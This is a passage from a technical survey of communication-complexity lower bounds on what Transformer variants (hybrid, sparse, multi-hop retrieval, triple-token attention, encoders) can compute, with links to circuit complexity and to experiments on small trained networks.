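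The proof still works with many more linear layers. For L = 2, the prompt has about K^14 tokens, and the argument holds even if the extra messages total K^12.5 bits. So about n^0.87 linear layers, a number that grows with the prompt length n, would not be enough either.

The argument also covers hybrids with L full layers, provided that no linear layers directly follow the first full layer. The proof needs player −1 to learn nothing after one epoch about which of the selected tables player 1 holds, and a linear layer's running total could carry that information.

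The theorem shows that a hybrid with L − 1 full-attention layers cannot match a model made only of L + 1 full-attention layers. It does not separate the hybrid from a model with just one more full-attention layer, because a model made only of L such layers also fails on this task.

### Sparse attention

Sparse attention keeps the ordinary weights but lets each token read only part of the prompt. In the version Ye and colleagues analyse, the layer divides the prompt into blocks of B tokens and compresses each block into a short summary of Hdp bits. Each token uses the summaries to score the blocks, then reads only the k highest-scoring blocks in full.

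Ye and colleagues prove that one such layer needs bandwidth of at least order B log n to match pairs of numbers that cancel, a task full attention can do with a single small head.

In the proof, each block belongs to one player, who sends a summary of it to the player with the last token. That player may then ask k of the others for their complete blocks. Suppose the summaries are so short that two different sets of B numbers, S and T, have the same summary. Let v be a number in S but not in T.

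1. Fill every block with either S or T. All summaries are now equal, so the choice of blocks cannot depend on which blocks contain S.
2. Put T into the k blocks that the last player selects.
3. Let the last token be −v. It has a partner if any other block contains S, and none if they all contain T.

The last player receives the same information in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Each set of B numbers must therefore have a different summary, which takes on the order of B log n bits when B is much smaller than n. The third step requires at least one unselected block, so there must be more than k blocks. If the layer reads all the blocks in full, it is ordinary attention and the bound no longer holds.

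With a bandwidth of 131,072 bits and numbers up to a million, the summaries become too short only when blocks have more than about 18,000 tokens, so the bound does not apply to smaller blocks. The proof also covers only a single layer. In a deeper model, the tokens of a block could exchange information with other blocks before the layer compresses them.

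## Protocols in which the players' inputs overlap

In the protocols so far, each player held a separate part of the prompt. For two kinds of attention, dividing the prompt this way requires too much communication. The first kind lets a token follow a chain of retrievals, in which the first token it retrieves determines the next. The second scores three tokens together, so a single term of the sum can involve tokens that belong to different players. Proofs for both kinds give the players overlapping inputs.

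The usual model with overlapping inputs is the *number-on-the-forehead* protocol, which Chandra, Furst and Lipton introduced in 1983. The input is divided into one part per player, and each player sees every part except their own, as if it were written on their forehead. Every player hears every message.

The overlap makes some problems very easy. Suppose three players must decide whether three m-bit strings are all equal. The first player sees the second and third strings and announces whether they are equal. The second player announces whether the first and third are equal. Two bits are enough, whereas players who each held one string would need at least m bits. Lower bounds are therefore harder to prove in this model.

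### Composing functions with one part hidden

Suppose a prompt lists the tables of m functions f₁, …, f_m, each with N entries from 1 to N, and ends with a starting value x. The answer is f₁(f₂(…f_m(x))). There are m + 1 players. Player m + 1 sees all the tables but not x, and each other player j sees x and every table except f_j. Each player speaks once, in the order m + 1, m, …, 1, and player 1 announces the answer.

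The speaking order is essential. With two functions, if player 1 spoke before player 2, player 1 could announce f₂(x) and player 2 could look up the answer in f₁. For tables with a million entries, this takes 40 bits. In the prescribed order, player 2 has to describe f₁ without knowing which entry is needed.

*One-way multiparty communication lower bound for pointer jumping with applications* (Viola and Wigderson, 2009) proves that for every fixed m the players need at least on the order of N^(1/m) bits, even if they use randomness. Wigderson had earlier proved the three-player case, where the bound is of order √N. The prompt has n = mN + 1 tokens, so the bound is also of order n^(1/m).

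The hard inputs for two functions use only part of the tables. Let b be √N, rounded down. The starting value x is one of b numbers, f₂ sends each of them to one of b positions reserved for it, and f₁ holds one bit at each of these b² positions. For N = 9, take f₂ = (2, 6, 7) and let f₁ hold the bits 011 001 010. Player 3 does not know x but can announce the answers for x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 1, 1 and 0, and everyone who sees x then knows the answer. This protocol uses about √N bits, and by the theorem no protocol does much better on such inputs.

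The proof removes one player at a time. For two functions, suppose a protocol uses c bits.

1. Player 3's message does not depend on x. Some message is the right one for at least a 2^(−c) fraction of all pairs of tables, so fix it in advance and dismiss player 3.
2. Players 2 and 1 now run the rest of the protocol for all b values of x, using at most cb bits. Whenever the fixed message is the right one, they obtain b entries of f₁, one from each block of b bits.
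3. These are b separate INDEX problems. With far fewer than b² bits, the chance of solving all of them is exponentially small in b.

If c were a small enough fraction of b, the players would succeed with probability at least 2^(−c) despite having too few bits for step 3, which is a contradiction. With more functions, each removal leaves a problem with one fewer player and b times as many chains to follow.

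### One attention layer among recurrent layers

Hybrid models such as Kimi K3 and OLMo Hybrid consist of repeated blocks, each with one full-attention layer and several recurrent layers that need less compute. The full-attention layer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. In some newer designs, later layers in the block can also read the k stored tokens with the highest attention scores. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) proves a limit on what one such block can compose.

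Giving each player a separate table requires a lot of communication when a recurrent layer follows the attention layer. The recurrent layer carries a state to the last token, and this state depends on the attention outputs of all the table tokens. Each output can mix entries of f₁ and f₂, so a player who held only one table would need a message for every token. A player who sees both tables can compute the state without communicating.

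For two functions, the prompt lists f₁, then f₂, then x, and the block must output f₁(f₂(x)) at the last token. The three players simulate it as follows:

1. **Player 3** sees both tables. No earlier token depends on x, because x comes last and the block is causal. So player 3 can run the entire block on the 2N table tokens. For each recurrent layer before the attention layer, player 3 sends the state at the end of each table. For each recurrent layer after it, player 3 sends the state at the end of the second table.
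2. **Player 2** sees f₁ and x. The states from player 3 let player 2 compute the embedding with which the last token enters the attention layer, and so its queries. For each head, player 2 sends the weighted sum of the values in f₁'s table and the total weight. If the later layers may read stored tokens, player 2 also sends the keys, values and scores of the k highest-scoring tokens in that table.
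3. **Player 1** sees f₂ and x. Starting from the states at the end of the first table, player 1 computes the remaining tokens, adds their terms to the sums and divides. The k highest-scoring tokens overall are among the best k in each part, so player 1 can pick them out. Player 1 then runs the later layers on the last token and announces the answer.

Suppose each recurrent state has Hd numbers, as many as the attention layer's output, and the block has A recurrent layers before the attention layer and B after it. The messages then total at most a constant times Hdp(A + B + k + 1) bits. The block can compose two functions only if Hdp(A + B + k + 1) is at least of order √N. Setting k = 0 gives the bound for an ordinary hybrid block.

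Eitan and colleagues leave A out of their formula because their player 3 sends only the state of the last recurrent layer before attention. That message is too short, since continuing a stack of recurrent layers requires the state of every layer. No bound without A can hold, because a stack of 2N recurrent layers can compose the functions before attention starts. Each of the first N layers stores one entry of f₂, and the layer that stores entry x adds f₂(x) to the last token. The next N layers do the same with f₁. Each layer needs only a few numbers of order log N bits each.

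The simulation also works if f₂ comes first in the prompt, but x has to come last. If x came first, player 3 could not compute any of the states.

For hybrids with a single full-attention layer, the exponent 1/2 is much better than the 1/1,024 in the theorem of Ye and colleagues, although their theorem also covers several full-attention layers. The protocol with overlapping inputs does not extend to a second full-attention layer. After the first, each of the N tokens in f₂'s table can contain information about f₁. Player 1 does not see f₁, so it would need a separate message for each token. No such bound could hold for two full-attention layers, because they can compose two functions with little bandwidth.

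The √N bound is weaker than the bound for attention alone. For the earlier example layer with 64 heads, the bound of Peng and colleagues applies once tables have about 10,000 entries. If three recurrent layers with states of 8,192 numbers follow that layer, the messages total 525,312 bits. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the tables would need about 276 billion entries before the √N bound applied. The constant in Viola and Wigderson's general theorem is 4^(−300) for three players, so with that constant the result is purely asymptotic.

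Eitan and colleagues leave open whether √N is the right order. The drop from N log N to √N may mean that recurrent layers help an attention layer compose functions, or only that the communication bound is weak.

### Following a chain of stored tokens

The top-k design fails because it collects only tokens that the last token itself scores highly. To compose two functions, the last token should first find the entry f₂(x) and then the entry of f₁ that it points to. Eitan and colleagues therefore propose *multi-hop retrieval*. In the first hop, each token retrieves its k₁ highest-scoring predecessors. In the second, it also retrieves the k₂ highest-scoring predecessors of each of those, and so on for m hops. The later layers of the block attend only to the retrieved tokens, using the keys and values that the full-attention layer already stored.

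A block with m hops can compose m functions with one head, a single layer after the attention layer, and k₁ = … = k_m = 1. The embedding has 4m + 7 numbers, and the precision is of order log n. The construction chooses the scores so that each table token's best predecessor is the next entry in the chain. A token in table f_r with the value v gives entry a of table f_s the score

−(a − v)² + 1 if s = r − 1, and −(a − v)² otherwise

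The score is 1 for entry v of the next table to apply and at most 0 for everything else. The last token uses the same rule with v = x and s = m.

For example, let f₂ = (3, 1, 2), f₁ = (1, 3, 2) and x = 1. The last token's best predecessor is entry 1 of f₂, which holds 3. The best predecessor of that token is entry 3 of f₁, which holds 2. After two hops, the last token has access to itself and these two tokens. A final layer averages the three with equal weights. Only tokens from f₁ have a nonzero value, so the average is 2/3, and the output step multiplies this by 3 to get the answer, 2. The full-attention layer only chooses tokens here, and the block discards its ordinary output.

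One more function makes the task hard. Eitan and colleagues prove that a block with m hops needs a capacity of order N^(1/(m+1)) to compose m + 1 functions. Here the capacity is Hdp·m·k₁k₂⋯k_m, to which one must again add the states of any recurrent layers before the attention layer. The proof uses m + 2 players. With two hops and three functions, the four players proceed as follows:

- Player 4, who does not see x, sends the recurrent states at the ends of the tables.
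- Player 3 does not see f₃. Player 3 finds the last token's best predecessors in the other two tables and sends their queries, keys, values and scores.
- Player 2 sees f₃ and completes the first hop. For each retrieved token, player 2 then finds the best predecessors outside f₂.
- Player 1 sees f₂, completes the second hop and announces the answer.

Players 3 and 2 also compute the ordinary attention output. A third hop would need another player after player 1, and the protocol has none. The capacity in the lower bound includes the number of retrieved tokens, so reading more tokens per hop cannot make up for a missing hop without a large increase in capacity. Small trained blocks showed a similar dependence on the number of hops.

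### Attention over three tokens

Ordinary attention scores pairs of tokens, the one that asks and the one it reads. Strassen attention, which Kozachinskiy and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores triples. Token i reads pairs of tokens (j, t), and the score of a pair is

a(i)·b(j) + b(j)·c(t) + c(t)·a(i)

where a, b and c are lists of numbers that the layer computes from each token's embedding. The output is a weighted average over all n² pairs, in which each pair contributes the entry-by-entry product of two values. A single layer can compose two functions this way, because one pair can consist of entry x of the first table it applies and the matching entry of the second.

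Players with separate inputs cannot simulate attention that scores triples of tokens with little communication. If Alice holds token j and Bob holds token t, neither can compute the term b(j)·c(t) alone, so Alice would have to send b(j) for each of her tokens. If the players' inputs overlap, some player may see both tokens and can add the pair's term to their own partial sums. Each player then sends only H(d + 1)p bits, as in the protocol for ordinary attention. The simulation works for every rule that scores triples, because a player who sees both tokens can compute any function of them.

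*Poly-Attention* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) uses such a simulation for a prompt with three functions. It concludes that one layer of Strassen attention needs at least N^(1−o(1)) heads to compose them, which for large N is more than N^c for any fixed c < 1. The bound assumes a head dimension of order log N and a precision that grows more slowly than any power of N. The paper argues that the same bound holds for *3-tensor attention*, which multiplies the three lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

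Their proof relies on a restricted problem, *myopic pointer jumping*. Each player lacks one function, as before. They see x and all functions that come earlier in the computation than the missing one, but only the next of those that come later. For the answer f₁(f₂(f₃(x))), the players see the following (Chakrabarti and colleagues number the functions in the opposite order):

| Player | Myopic view | Full view |
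|---|---|---|
| 3 | x, f₂ | x, f₂, f₁ |
| 2 | x, f₃, f₁ | x, f₃, f₁ |
| 1 | x, f₃, f₂ | x, f₃, f₂ |

In the myopic problem, Player 3 cannot work out in advance what f₁ does to the values of f₂. This restriction makes much stronger bounds possible. Amit Chakrabarti proved in *Lower Bounds for Multi-Player Pointer Jumping* (2006) that k myopic players need on the order of N/k bits, even with randomness. Suppose the first player sends αN bits for some small α. The next table has N entries, so the message reveals at most α bits about some entry. On inputs whose chain passes through that entry, a message that reveals nothing about it works almost as well. The second player can produce such a message alone, so the first player is unnecessary. Repeating this step leaves two players and the INDEX problem. For deterministic protocols, Brody showed in *The Maximum Communication Complexity of Multi-Party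 Pointer Jumping* that some single myopic player must send at least N/2 bits.

The simulation of Strassen attention does not fit the myopic model, however, because the weighted average includes pairs with one token from f₂ and one from f₁, and no myopic player sees both tables. The protocol of Chakrabarti and colleagues omits these pairs, so it does not reproduce the layer's output. Giving player 3 the table f₁ as well repairs the simulation, but the players then have the full view. Viola and Wigderson's theorem still applies, with f₃(x) as the hidden starting value, and gives a bandwidth of order √N. The argument therefore supports at least N^(1/2−o(1)) heads instead of N^(1−o(1)). The higher bound may still be true, but it needs another proof.

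*Poly-Attention* also treats attention over any fixed number of tokens. The score can be any sum of products of the tokens' lists, as long as each product involves at least two different tokens. For composition, a chain is enough. To compose two functions, the score a(i)·b(j) + b(j)·c(t) can equal a large multiple of

−(x − j)² − (v(j) − t)²

where j and t stand for positions within their tables and v(j) is the value at j. The weight then concentrates on the pair j = x and t = v(x). A chain of r + 1 tokens, including the one that asks, composes r functions with a single head. Such a layer runs in time of order n², like ordinary attention, because each product links only neighbours in the chain and the layer can sum over one token at a time. Strassen attention links the three tokens in a cycle and takes longer.

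Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that a chain of r tokens is too short for r functions unless the layer has N^(1−o(1)) heads. The proof has the same gap for r ≥ 3. With full views, the r players need on the order of N^(1/(r−1)) bits, so the proof supports a bandwidth bound of N^(1/2) for three functions and N^(1/3) for four. For r = 2, each player sees x and one of the two tables, no terms are missing, and the bound is of order N, as for ordinary attention.

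### Why the bounds are weaker

Every bound in the table concerns plain function composition with tables of N entries.

| Architecture | Functions | Necessary size | Players' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 2 | Hdp of order N log N | Separate |
| L state-space layers | L + 3 | d²p of order N/L³ | Separate |
| One attention layer with recurrent layers | 2 | Hdp times number of layers of order √N | Overlapping |
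| One block with m hops | m + 1 | Capacity of order N^(1/(m+1)) | Overlapping |
| One layer of attention over triples | 3 | Hdp of order √N | Overlapping |

When inputs are separate, a player can learn about another's table only through messages, and an INDEX argument shows that a useful message must describe most of the table. But when inputs overlap, each table is visible to all players but one. Players can combine several of the tables they see before sending a message, so a proof has to show that no such combination helps.

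The survey of results by Fischer and colleagues shows that, for two players with separate tables and one round too few, the best randomised protocol and the best lower bound differ by a factor of at most about log N. The gap is much larger for three players with overlapping inputs. If the last table holds single bits, *Dependent Random Graphs and Multiparty Pointer Jumping (2015)* cites √N as the best lower bound and gives a protocol that uses on the order of N·log log N/log N bits. The number of bits needed could be almost N, and any improvement in the lower bound would directly strengthen the results for hybrid blocks and for attention over triples.

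No lower bound for such tables can reach order N. *Sublinear Communication Protocols for Multi-Party Pointer Jumping and a Related Lower Bound* (Brody and Chakrabarti, 2008) gave the first protocol whose bit count grows more slowly than N, after several partial results had suggested a bound of order N. It uses on the order of N·√(log log N/log N) bits, which the 2015 protocol improves. The saving still grows only slowly with N: for a million entries, the 2015 protocol's factor of log log N/log N is about 0.22, ignoring the hidden constant.

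Bounds also shrink as the number of players grows. With a million entries, N^(1/m) is 1,000 for two functions, 100 for three and 10 for six. Viola and Wigderson's bound becomes trivial once the number of players reaches roughly √(log N). A strong bound for many more players would also be a result about circuits. ACC0 is the class of functions that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can compute with AND, OR and NOT gates and gates that count modulo a fixed number. Every function in ACC0 has a number-on-the-forehead protocol that uses little communication for some polylogarithmic number of players, however one divides the input. A bound of order N^ε for that many players, with any fixed ε > 0, would therefore prove that pointer jumping lies outside ACC0. The possibility of such a proof is Amit Chakrabarti's main reason for studying the problem.

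## Why the method does not yet cover bidirectional models

The one-layer bounds also hold for bidirectional Transformers (encoders), because they concern a last token that attends to the whole prompt and receives the same sums in both kinds of model. For two or more layers, the proof by Chen and colleagues works only for causal models, because it needs the players to forget what they hear, and in an encoder they cannot. A comparable bound for encoders with more than a few layers would also solve an open problem about circuits.

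### What the players learn when attention goes both ways

In the four-player task with the answer F(w, G(x)), player 2 holds the table F, which comes at the start of the prompt, and player 1 holds G. In an encoder, the tokens of F attend to G, so after one layer their embeddings depend on G. Player 2 needs these embeddings to answer requests in the second epoch, so it must collect replies from player 1 and keep them.

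This removes the saving that the lower bound relies on, because player 2's second reply to player −1 can now depend on G. The proof would then have to fix more bits than it can gain.

A cleverer proof would not help, because the players can now solve the task in two epochs. In the first epoch, the player with the longest part collects the rest of the prompt. In the second, that player sends the answer to player −1.

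Dividing the prompt differently does not help either. If one token fits into 2Hdp bits, the same shortcut works for whichever player holds the most tokens.

The protocol lets a party pool everything its tokens receive, which the tokens of a real encoder do not do. A better model would divide the input among many parties, each with little memory. Models of parallel computation work this way, but the relevant lower bounds known for them depend on a conjecture.

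### Simulating a circuit with an encoder

Michael Hahn suggested in a 2020 footnote that unconditional bounds for encoders would imply new bounds for circuits, and Chen and colleagues worked out the argument for circuits of symmetric gates. A symmetric gate, such as majority or parity, reads any number of bits, and its output depends only on how many of them are 1. A circuit's size s is its number of wires, and its depth is its number of layers of gates.

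Chen and colleagues show that an encoder with 6L layers can simulate any symmetric circuit of depth L on n bits. The encoder needs H = d = 5s/n, so its bandwidth is of order (s/n)², apart from the factor p.

Suppose a gate reads w bits, of which c are 1, and outputs f(c). The encoder computes this as follows:

1. If w is at most H, one position reads the bits with w retrieval heads, one per bit. Its position-wise function adds them up.
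2. If w is larger, the encoder divides the bits into groups of H and assigns a position to each group. In the first layer, each of these positions adds up its own group. In the second, a single head attends equally to all of them, using the number of the gate as the address. The head obtains the average of the partial sums, and multiplying by the number of groups gives c.
3. Four more layers look up f(c). For each possible count t, they compute a number that is f(t) if c = t and 0 otherwise, and then they add up these numbers.

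For example, let H = 3, and let a parity gate read the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. The partial sums are 2 and 1, their average is 1.5, and 2 · 1.5 = 3. Since 3 is odd, the gate outputs 1.

All gates in one layer of the circuit must fit into the encoder's n positions. Gates with few inputs share a position until its heads run out, and together they take at most about 2n/5 positions. Gates with more than H inputs take at most another 2n/5.

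For a million bits, 10 million wires and p = 20, this gives H = d = 50 and a bandwidth of 50,000. If someone proved that no 18-layer encoder of this size can perform some task on a million bits, then no depth-3 symmetric circuit with 10 million wires could perform it either. In general, a lower bound of n^ε on the bandwidth of 18-layer encoders would imply that depth-3 symmetric circuits need about n^(1+ε/2) wires.

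Nobody has proved such a bound for an explicit function. When Chen and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers could not even rule out that depth-3 symmetric circuits with O(n) wires compute every function of interest. Much weaker results for encoders would also be new. A bandwidth bound of order (log n)⁴ would already imply that about n(log n)^1.5 wires are needed, so the barrier also makes it hard to prove limits on small encoders.

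The argument does not need as many as 18 layers. Chen and colleagues use four layers for each look-up of f(c) so that the position-wise networks can stay simple. If the position-wise functions may be arbitrary, as in the bounds for causal models, the function in the second layer can output f(c) directly. Two encoder layers then simulate one circuit layer, so a bound for six-layer encoders would have the same consequence. The argument does not show this for encoders with two or three layers, so a better communication model might still yield a bound for them.

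### Why symmetric gates are hard to analyse

Many lower bounds for threshold circuits use random restrictions, which fix most input bits at random and leave a few free. As *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a threshold gate then probably becomes constant, because the fixed bits already decide the comparison. Many gates disappear and the circuit becomes simple enough to analyse. A parity gate never becomes constant, since flipping any free bit flips its output.

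In *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015), Kane and Williams proved that depth-3 majority circuits need about n^1.5 gates and n^2.5 wires for a certain explicit function, but the method gives no comparable bounds for depth-3 circuits of general symmetric gates.

### Weights that differ between positions

The circuit simulation needs different weights at different positions because each position represents different gates. The theorem for causal models also allows such weights. If encoders had to use the same weights at every position, a lower bound for them would be easy to prove but not very informative.

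If an encoder uses the same weights at every position, has ordinary position-wise networks, and has a bandwidth that is a small enough power of n, then its weights take fewer than n bits and it runs in fewer than n³ steps. By the time hierarchy theorem with advice, there is a task that can be solved in n⁴ steps but that no algorithm can solve in n³ steps, even with a little extra information for each input length. The weights count as that extra information, so no encoder of this kind can perform the task at any fixed depth.

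Chen and colleagues consider this result uninteresting because it would hold for any short program and relies on no property of attention. The hard task is also artificial. It exists because an algorithm with more time can run all the faster algorithms and give a different answer from each of them on some input.

### Filler tokens after the prompt

The same barrier affects causal models if filler tokens, such as a row of dots, follow the prompt. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) assigns a filler token to every gate and every wire of a threshold circuit. Two Transformer layers then simulate one layer of the circuit. The first copies the value of each gate to its outgoing wires, and the second adds up the values on the wires that enter each gate. The construction works with causal attention, a fixed number of heads, and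 a dimension and precision of order log n.

London and Kanade conclude that with a polynomial number of filler tokens, Transformers of fixed depth and this size compute exactly the functions in the threshold circuit class TC0. Proving that none of these models can compute a task, however many filler tokens they get, would therefore also prove that the task is outside TC0.

L-sequential composition becomes easier if the query is followed by one filler token for each token of the prompt. In the first layer, each filler token copies its counterpart and reads the query. The filler tokens can then follow the encoder's short solution, in which every later look-up goes to an earlier part of the prompt. A small causal model can thus compose three tables in three layers, which the theorem rules out when the prompt ends with the query. In the communication protocol, player −1 now holds as many tokens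 as all the other players combined and may receive the whole prompt.

### Other ways to prove limits

Three other methods give limits for multi-layer Transformers, and two of them cover encoders. Each of the three makes assumptions that the communication method avoids.

| Method | Restrictions on the network | Unproved assumption | Limit | Encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication protocols | Bandwidth below a small power of n | None | L layers cannot perform L-sequential composition | One layer only |
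| Threshold circuits | Precision of order log n, simple position-wise functions | The task lies outside TC0 | No fixed depth is enough | Yes |
| Parallel computation | Hd below a power of n | One-versus-two cycle conjecture | Graph connectivity needs depth of order log n | Yes |
| Counting logic | Same parameters for every n, rounding outside attention | None | k + 1 layers can do more than k | No |

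Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that Transformers of fixed depth with precision of order log n compute only functions in TC0. According to London and Kanade, David Chiang extended this to precision that grows as a power of n. The proof builds a threshold circuit for each operation in a layer. Threshold circuits of constant depth can multiply, divide, approximate exponentials and add n numbers, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. The proof covers both unidirectional and bidirectional attention, because the circuit computes all pairs of tokens at once. However, the position-wise networks must be ordinary ones, because an arbitrary function of a long embedding may need an exponentially large circuit.

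It follows that no fixed-depth Transformer can solve a problem outside TC0. Applying this to a specific problem usually requires a conjecture. For example, if TC0 does not contain every problem solvable in polynomial time, fixed-depth Transformers cannot solve the hardest of those problems.

One could try to avoid the conjecture by comparing circuit sizes, but the known lower bounds are too weak. A circuit needs at least on the order of n² wires to simulate a single attention layer, while the best lower bounds for threshold circuits of arbitrary fixed depth D have the form n^(1+c^(−D)), with a constant c > 1. For c = 2 and D = 3, this is n^1.125. Parity also satisfies such a bound, yet a small causal Transformer can compute it. The n^2.5 bound of Kane and Williams exceeds n², but it is for depth 3, which leaves little room for the sums, exponentials and division in an attention layer.

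Stronger limits are known when all numbers have constant precision, including the running sums inside attention. London and Kanade show that such Transformers, with dimension of order log n, compute only functions in AC0, the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Parity is not in AC0, so these Transformers cannot compute it at any fixed depth. London and Kanade also prove that for every depth, there is a larger depth at which the model can compute strictly more functions if it gets a polynomial number of filler tokens. These results do not rely on unproven conjectures and they cover encoders, but constant precision is a severe restriction. For example, with four bits before the binary point and four after it, a running sum cannot exceed 15.9375, so a head cannot count to 16.

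Sanford and colleagues translate Transformers into massively parallel computation, a model of large computing clusters. Each machine has a memory of N^δ′ words, where N is the number of tokens and δ′ is less than 1. In each round, a machine can do any computation on its memory, but it can send and receive only as many words as its memory holds. No machine ever has the whole input, so the players' shortcut for encoders does not work here.

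Suppose Hd is at most of order N^δ, with δ smaller than δ′. Some machines hold the tokens and compute queries, keys and values. A separate machine for each pair of tokens computes their inner product. The remaining machines deliver the embeddings and add up the terms for each token. An attention layer takes on the order of 1/(δ′ − δ) rounds, because a machine can add only N^(δ′−δ) terms of N^δ words at a time. With δ = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.6, for example, a machine can add √N terms at a time, so adding N terms takes two rounds.

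Sanford and colleagues use the one-versus-two cycle conjecture, which also gave the depth bound for k-hop induction heads, to bound the depth needed to decide whether a graph is connected. If the graph's components have diameters of up to D, where D is at least a fixed power of N, the depth must be at least of order log D, provided that Hd is at most of order D^(1−ε) for some constant ε > 0. They also construct encoders that find the connected components with a depth of order log D, so the bound is the best possible up to a constant factor.

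The translation loses constant factors, so the method cannot separate L layers from L + 1. The method also depends entirely on the conjecture. In 2024, Sanford and colleagues described connectivity in sparse graphs as a basic problem on which researchers had made little progress.

**Counting logic.** *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves an unconditional depth hierarchy for causal Transformers that round every number to a fixed precision except inside attention. The exception is necessary because attention weights with fixed precision would all round to zero once the input was long enough. These Transformers use the same parameters for all input lengths, whereas Chen and colleagues let the parameters depend on the input length n.

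The hard tasks use strings of a's and b's. The language L_k contains the strings that start with a and have k alternating blocks, so aabbba belongs to L_3. Yang and colleagues show that k layers can recognise L_(k+2) but not L_(k+3).

Their proof uses a logic whose formulas compare counts of symbols seen so far, and a formula's nesting depth corresponds exactly to the number of layers. To see why one more block requires one more layer, we can represent each position in a string by a point whose coordinates are the numbers of a's and b's up to that position. A string is a path that moves right for each a and up for each b. Formulas of depth 1 compare weighted counts, for example "twice the number of a's is at most three times the number of b's", and each comparison divides the plane along a straight line.

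A network of fixed size and precision has only finitely many such lines, so some large rectangle contains none of them. Yang and colleagues consider only strings whose paths pass through this rectangle, with a fixed beginning and a fixed end. Inside the rectangle, the comparisons always give the same results, so one level of the formula is unnecessary. Repeating this step eventually leaves a formula of depth 1, whose output does not depend on the order of the symbols in the relevant part. But the remaining strings still differ in the order of their symbols, so the formula cannot recognise the language.

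Trained models roughly followed the prediction. Accuracy was 100% on L_3 and 22% on L_4 with one layer, and 100% on L_5 and 37% on L_6 with three layers. Agreement was weaker at greater depth. Models with ten layers reached only 62% on L_12, which ten layers can recognise according to the theorem.

This hierarchy applies to a single network that must work for all lengths. Unlike the communication bound, it does not give the bandwidth a shallower network needs for prompts of a given length n. Yang and colleagues also prove a strict hierarchy for a logic that counts symbols in both directions. That result does not carry over directly to encoders, because an encoder without positional encodings cannot tell earlier tokens from later ones. Reordering its input only reorders its outputs in the same way.

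### The circuit bounds of 2026

AI-produced results in late 2026 improved circuit bounds, but not enough to remove the barrier. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), two papers, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic's AI model Claude, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis held that deciding whether a 3-CNF formula (an AND of clauses with three variables each) has a solution takes time exponential in the number of variables. Both papers give algorithms that count the solutions in subexponential time. The conditional limits on Transformers described above do not assume the hypothesis, so its refutation does not affect them.

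Fast counting leads to lower bounds by a method that Ryan Williams developed. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, use it as follows:

1. They encode a long computation as an enormous 3-CNF formula and define a function W that gives the bits of its first solution.
2. If W had small circuits, an algorithm could guess one of them and count the clauses that its output violates. A count of zero would prove that the formula has a solution.
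3. With fast counting, this would take much less time than the original computation. A hierarchy theorem says that some computations cannot be shortened so much, so W has no small circuits.

OpenAI had already used its counting algorithm to find a function that, for infinitely many n, needs on the order of n√(log n) two-input gates at any circuit depth. Wu and Wang proved that the bound still holds if the circuit may also contain a limited number of symmetric gates with any number of inputs.

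OpenAI's bound also implies a bound for circuits made entirely of symmetric gates. A symmetric gate with w inputs can be replaced by on the order of w two-input gates, which count the 1s and look up the output for that count. A symmetric circuit with s wires therefore becomes a circuit with on the order of s two-input gates, so the function needs on the order of n√(log n) wires in symmetric circuits of any depth, including depth 3.

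This is more than linear, but √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n, and a bandwidth bound of n^ε for encoders would require n^(1+ε/2) wires. The function is also far from explicit. It belongs to E^NP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle. As of October 2026, no superlinear lower bound was known for explicit functions, even against logarithmic-depth circuits of two-input gates, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026).

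The new bound does not yield limits on encoders either. The barrier argument derives circuit bounds from encoder bounds, and deriving encoder bounds from circuit bounds would require a circuit bound of more than n² wires.

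## What the bounds say about models in use

The many-layer theorem of Chen and colleagues rules out causal Transformers whose bandwidth Hdp is at most n^(2^(−4L)). For a prompt of a million tokens, this threshold is about 2.4 bits for one layer, 1.06 for two and 1.003 for three. The theorem also assumes a precision of at least log₂ n, which is about 20 bits here. Even a Transformer with a single head of dimension one has a bandwidth of at least that, so the theorem rules out no Transformer at this prompt length.

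Suppose a two-layer network has a bandwidth of 100,000 bits, about three quarters that of the earlier 64-head example. By the theorem's round exponent, it fails once prompts reach 10^1,280 tokens. The task's actual table sizes lower this to (16 · 100,000)^112, or about 10^695 tokens, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80).

| Layers | Bandwidth excluded at a million tokens | Prompt length that excludes a bandwidth of 100,000 |
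|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to about 990,000 | 125,000 tokens |
| 2 | Up to 1.06 | About 10^695 tokens |
| 3 | Up to 1.003 | About 10^6,600 tokens |

The first row uses the one-layer bound for composing two functions, with eight tokens per fact. The other rows use L-sequential composition. For a network with 32 layers, the required prompt length has more than 10^31 digits.

Better table sizes help only a little. The two-layer version with an exponent of nearly 1/6 still needs about 10^32 tokens to rule out a bandwidth of 100,000. Ruling it out at a million tokens would require an exponent of at least 5/6.

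For ordinary attention, the bounds that apply at realistic prompt lengths cover only a single layer. The next layer can get around the bottleneck they describe, and language models have dozens of layers.

Whether a model in use can perform a task with several steps depends on more than the existence of suitable weights, which is all that a lower bound concerns. Four questions matter:

1. Do any weights let a network of this size perform the task?
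2. Does training find such weights?
3. Are the prompts that people write as hard as the worst possible ones?
4. May the model write down intermediate steps before it answers?

A model can fail because training did not find suitable weights, even though they exist. It can also succeed on nearly every prompt when a theorem guarantees that it fails on at least one.

### Small networks trained to compose

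In 2024, Sanford and colleagues trained networks on k-hop induction heads and found that they needed ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, the same number that the researchers' construction uses. The networks had between 500,000 and 5 million parameters, and each learned the task for all values of k at once, with k stated in the prompt. Wider networks showed the same logarithmic pattern, and when training data were scarce, deeper networks generalised better.

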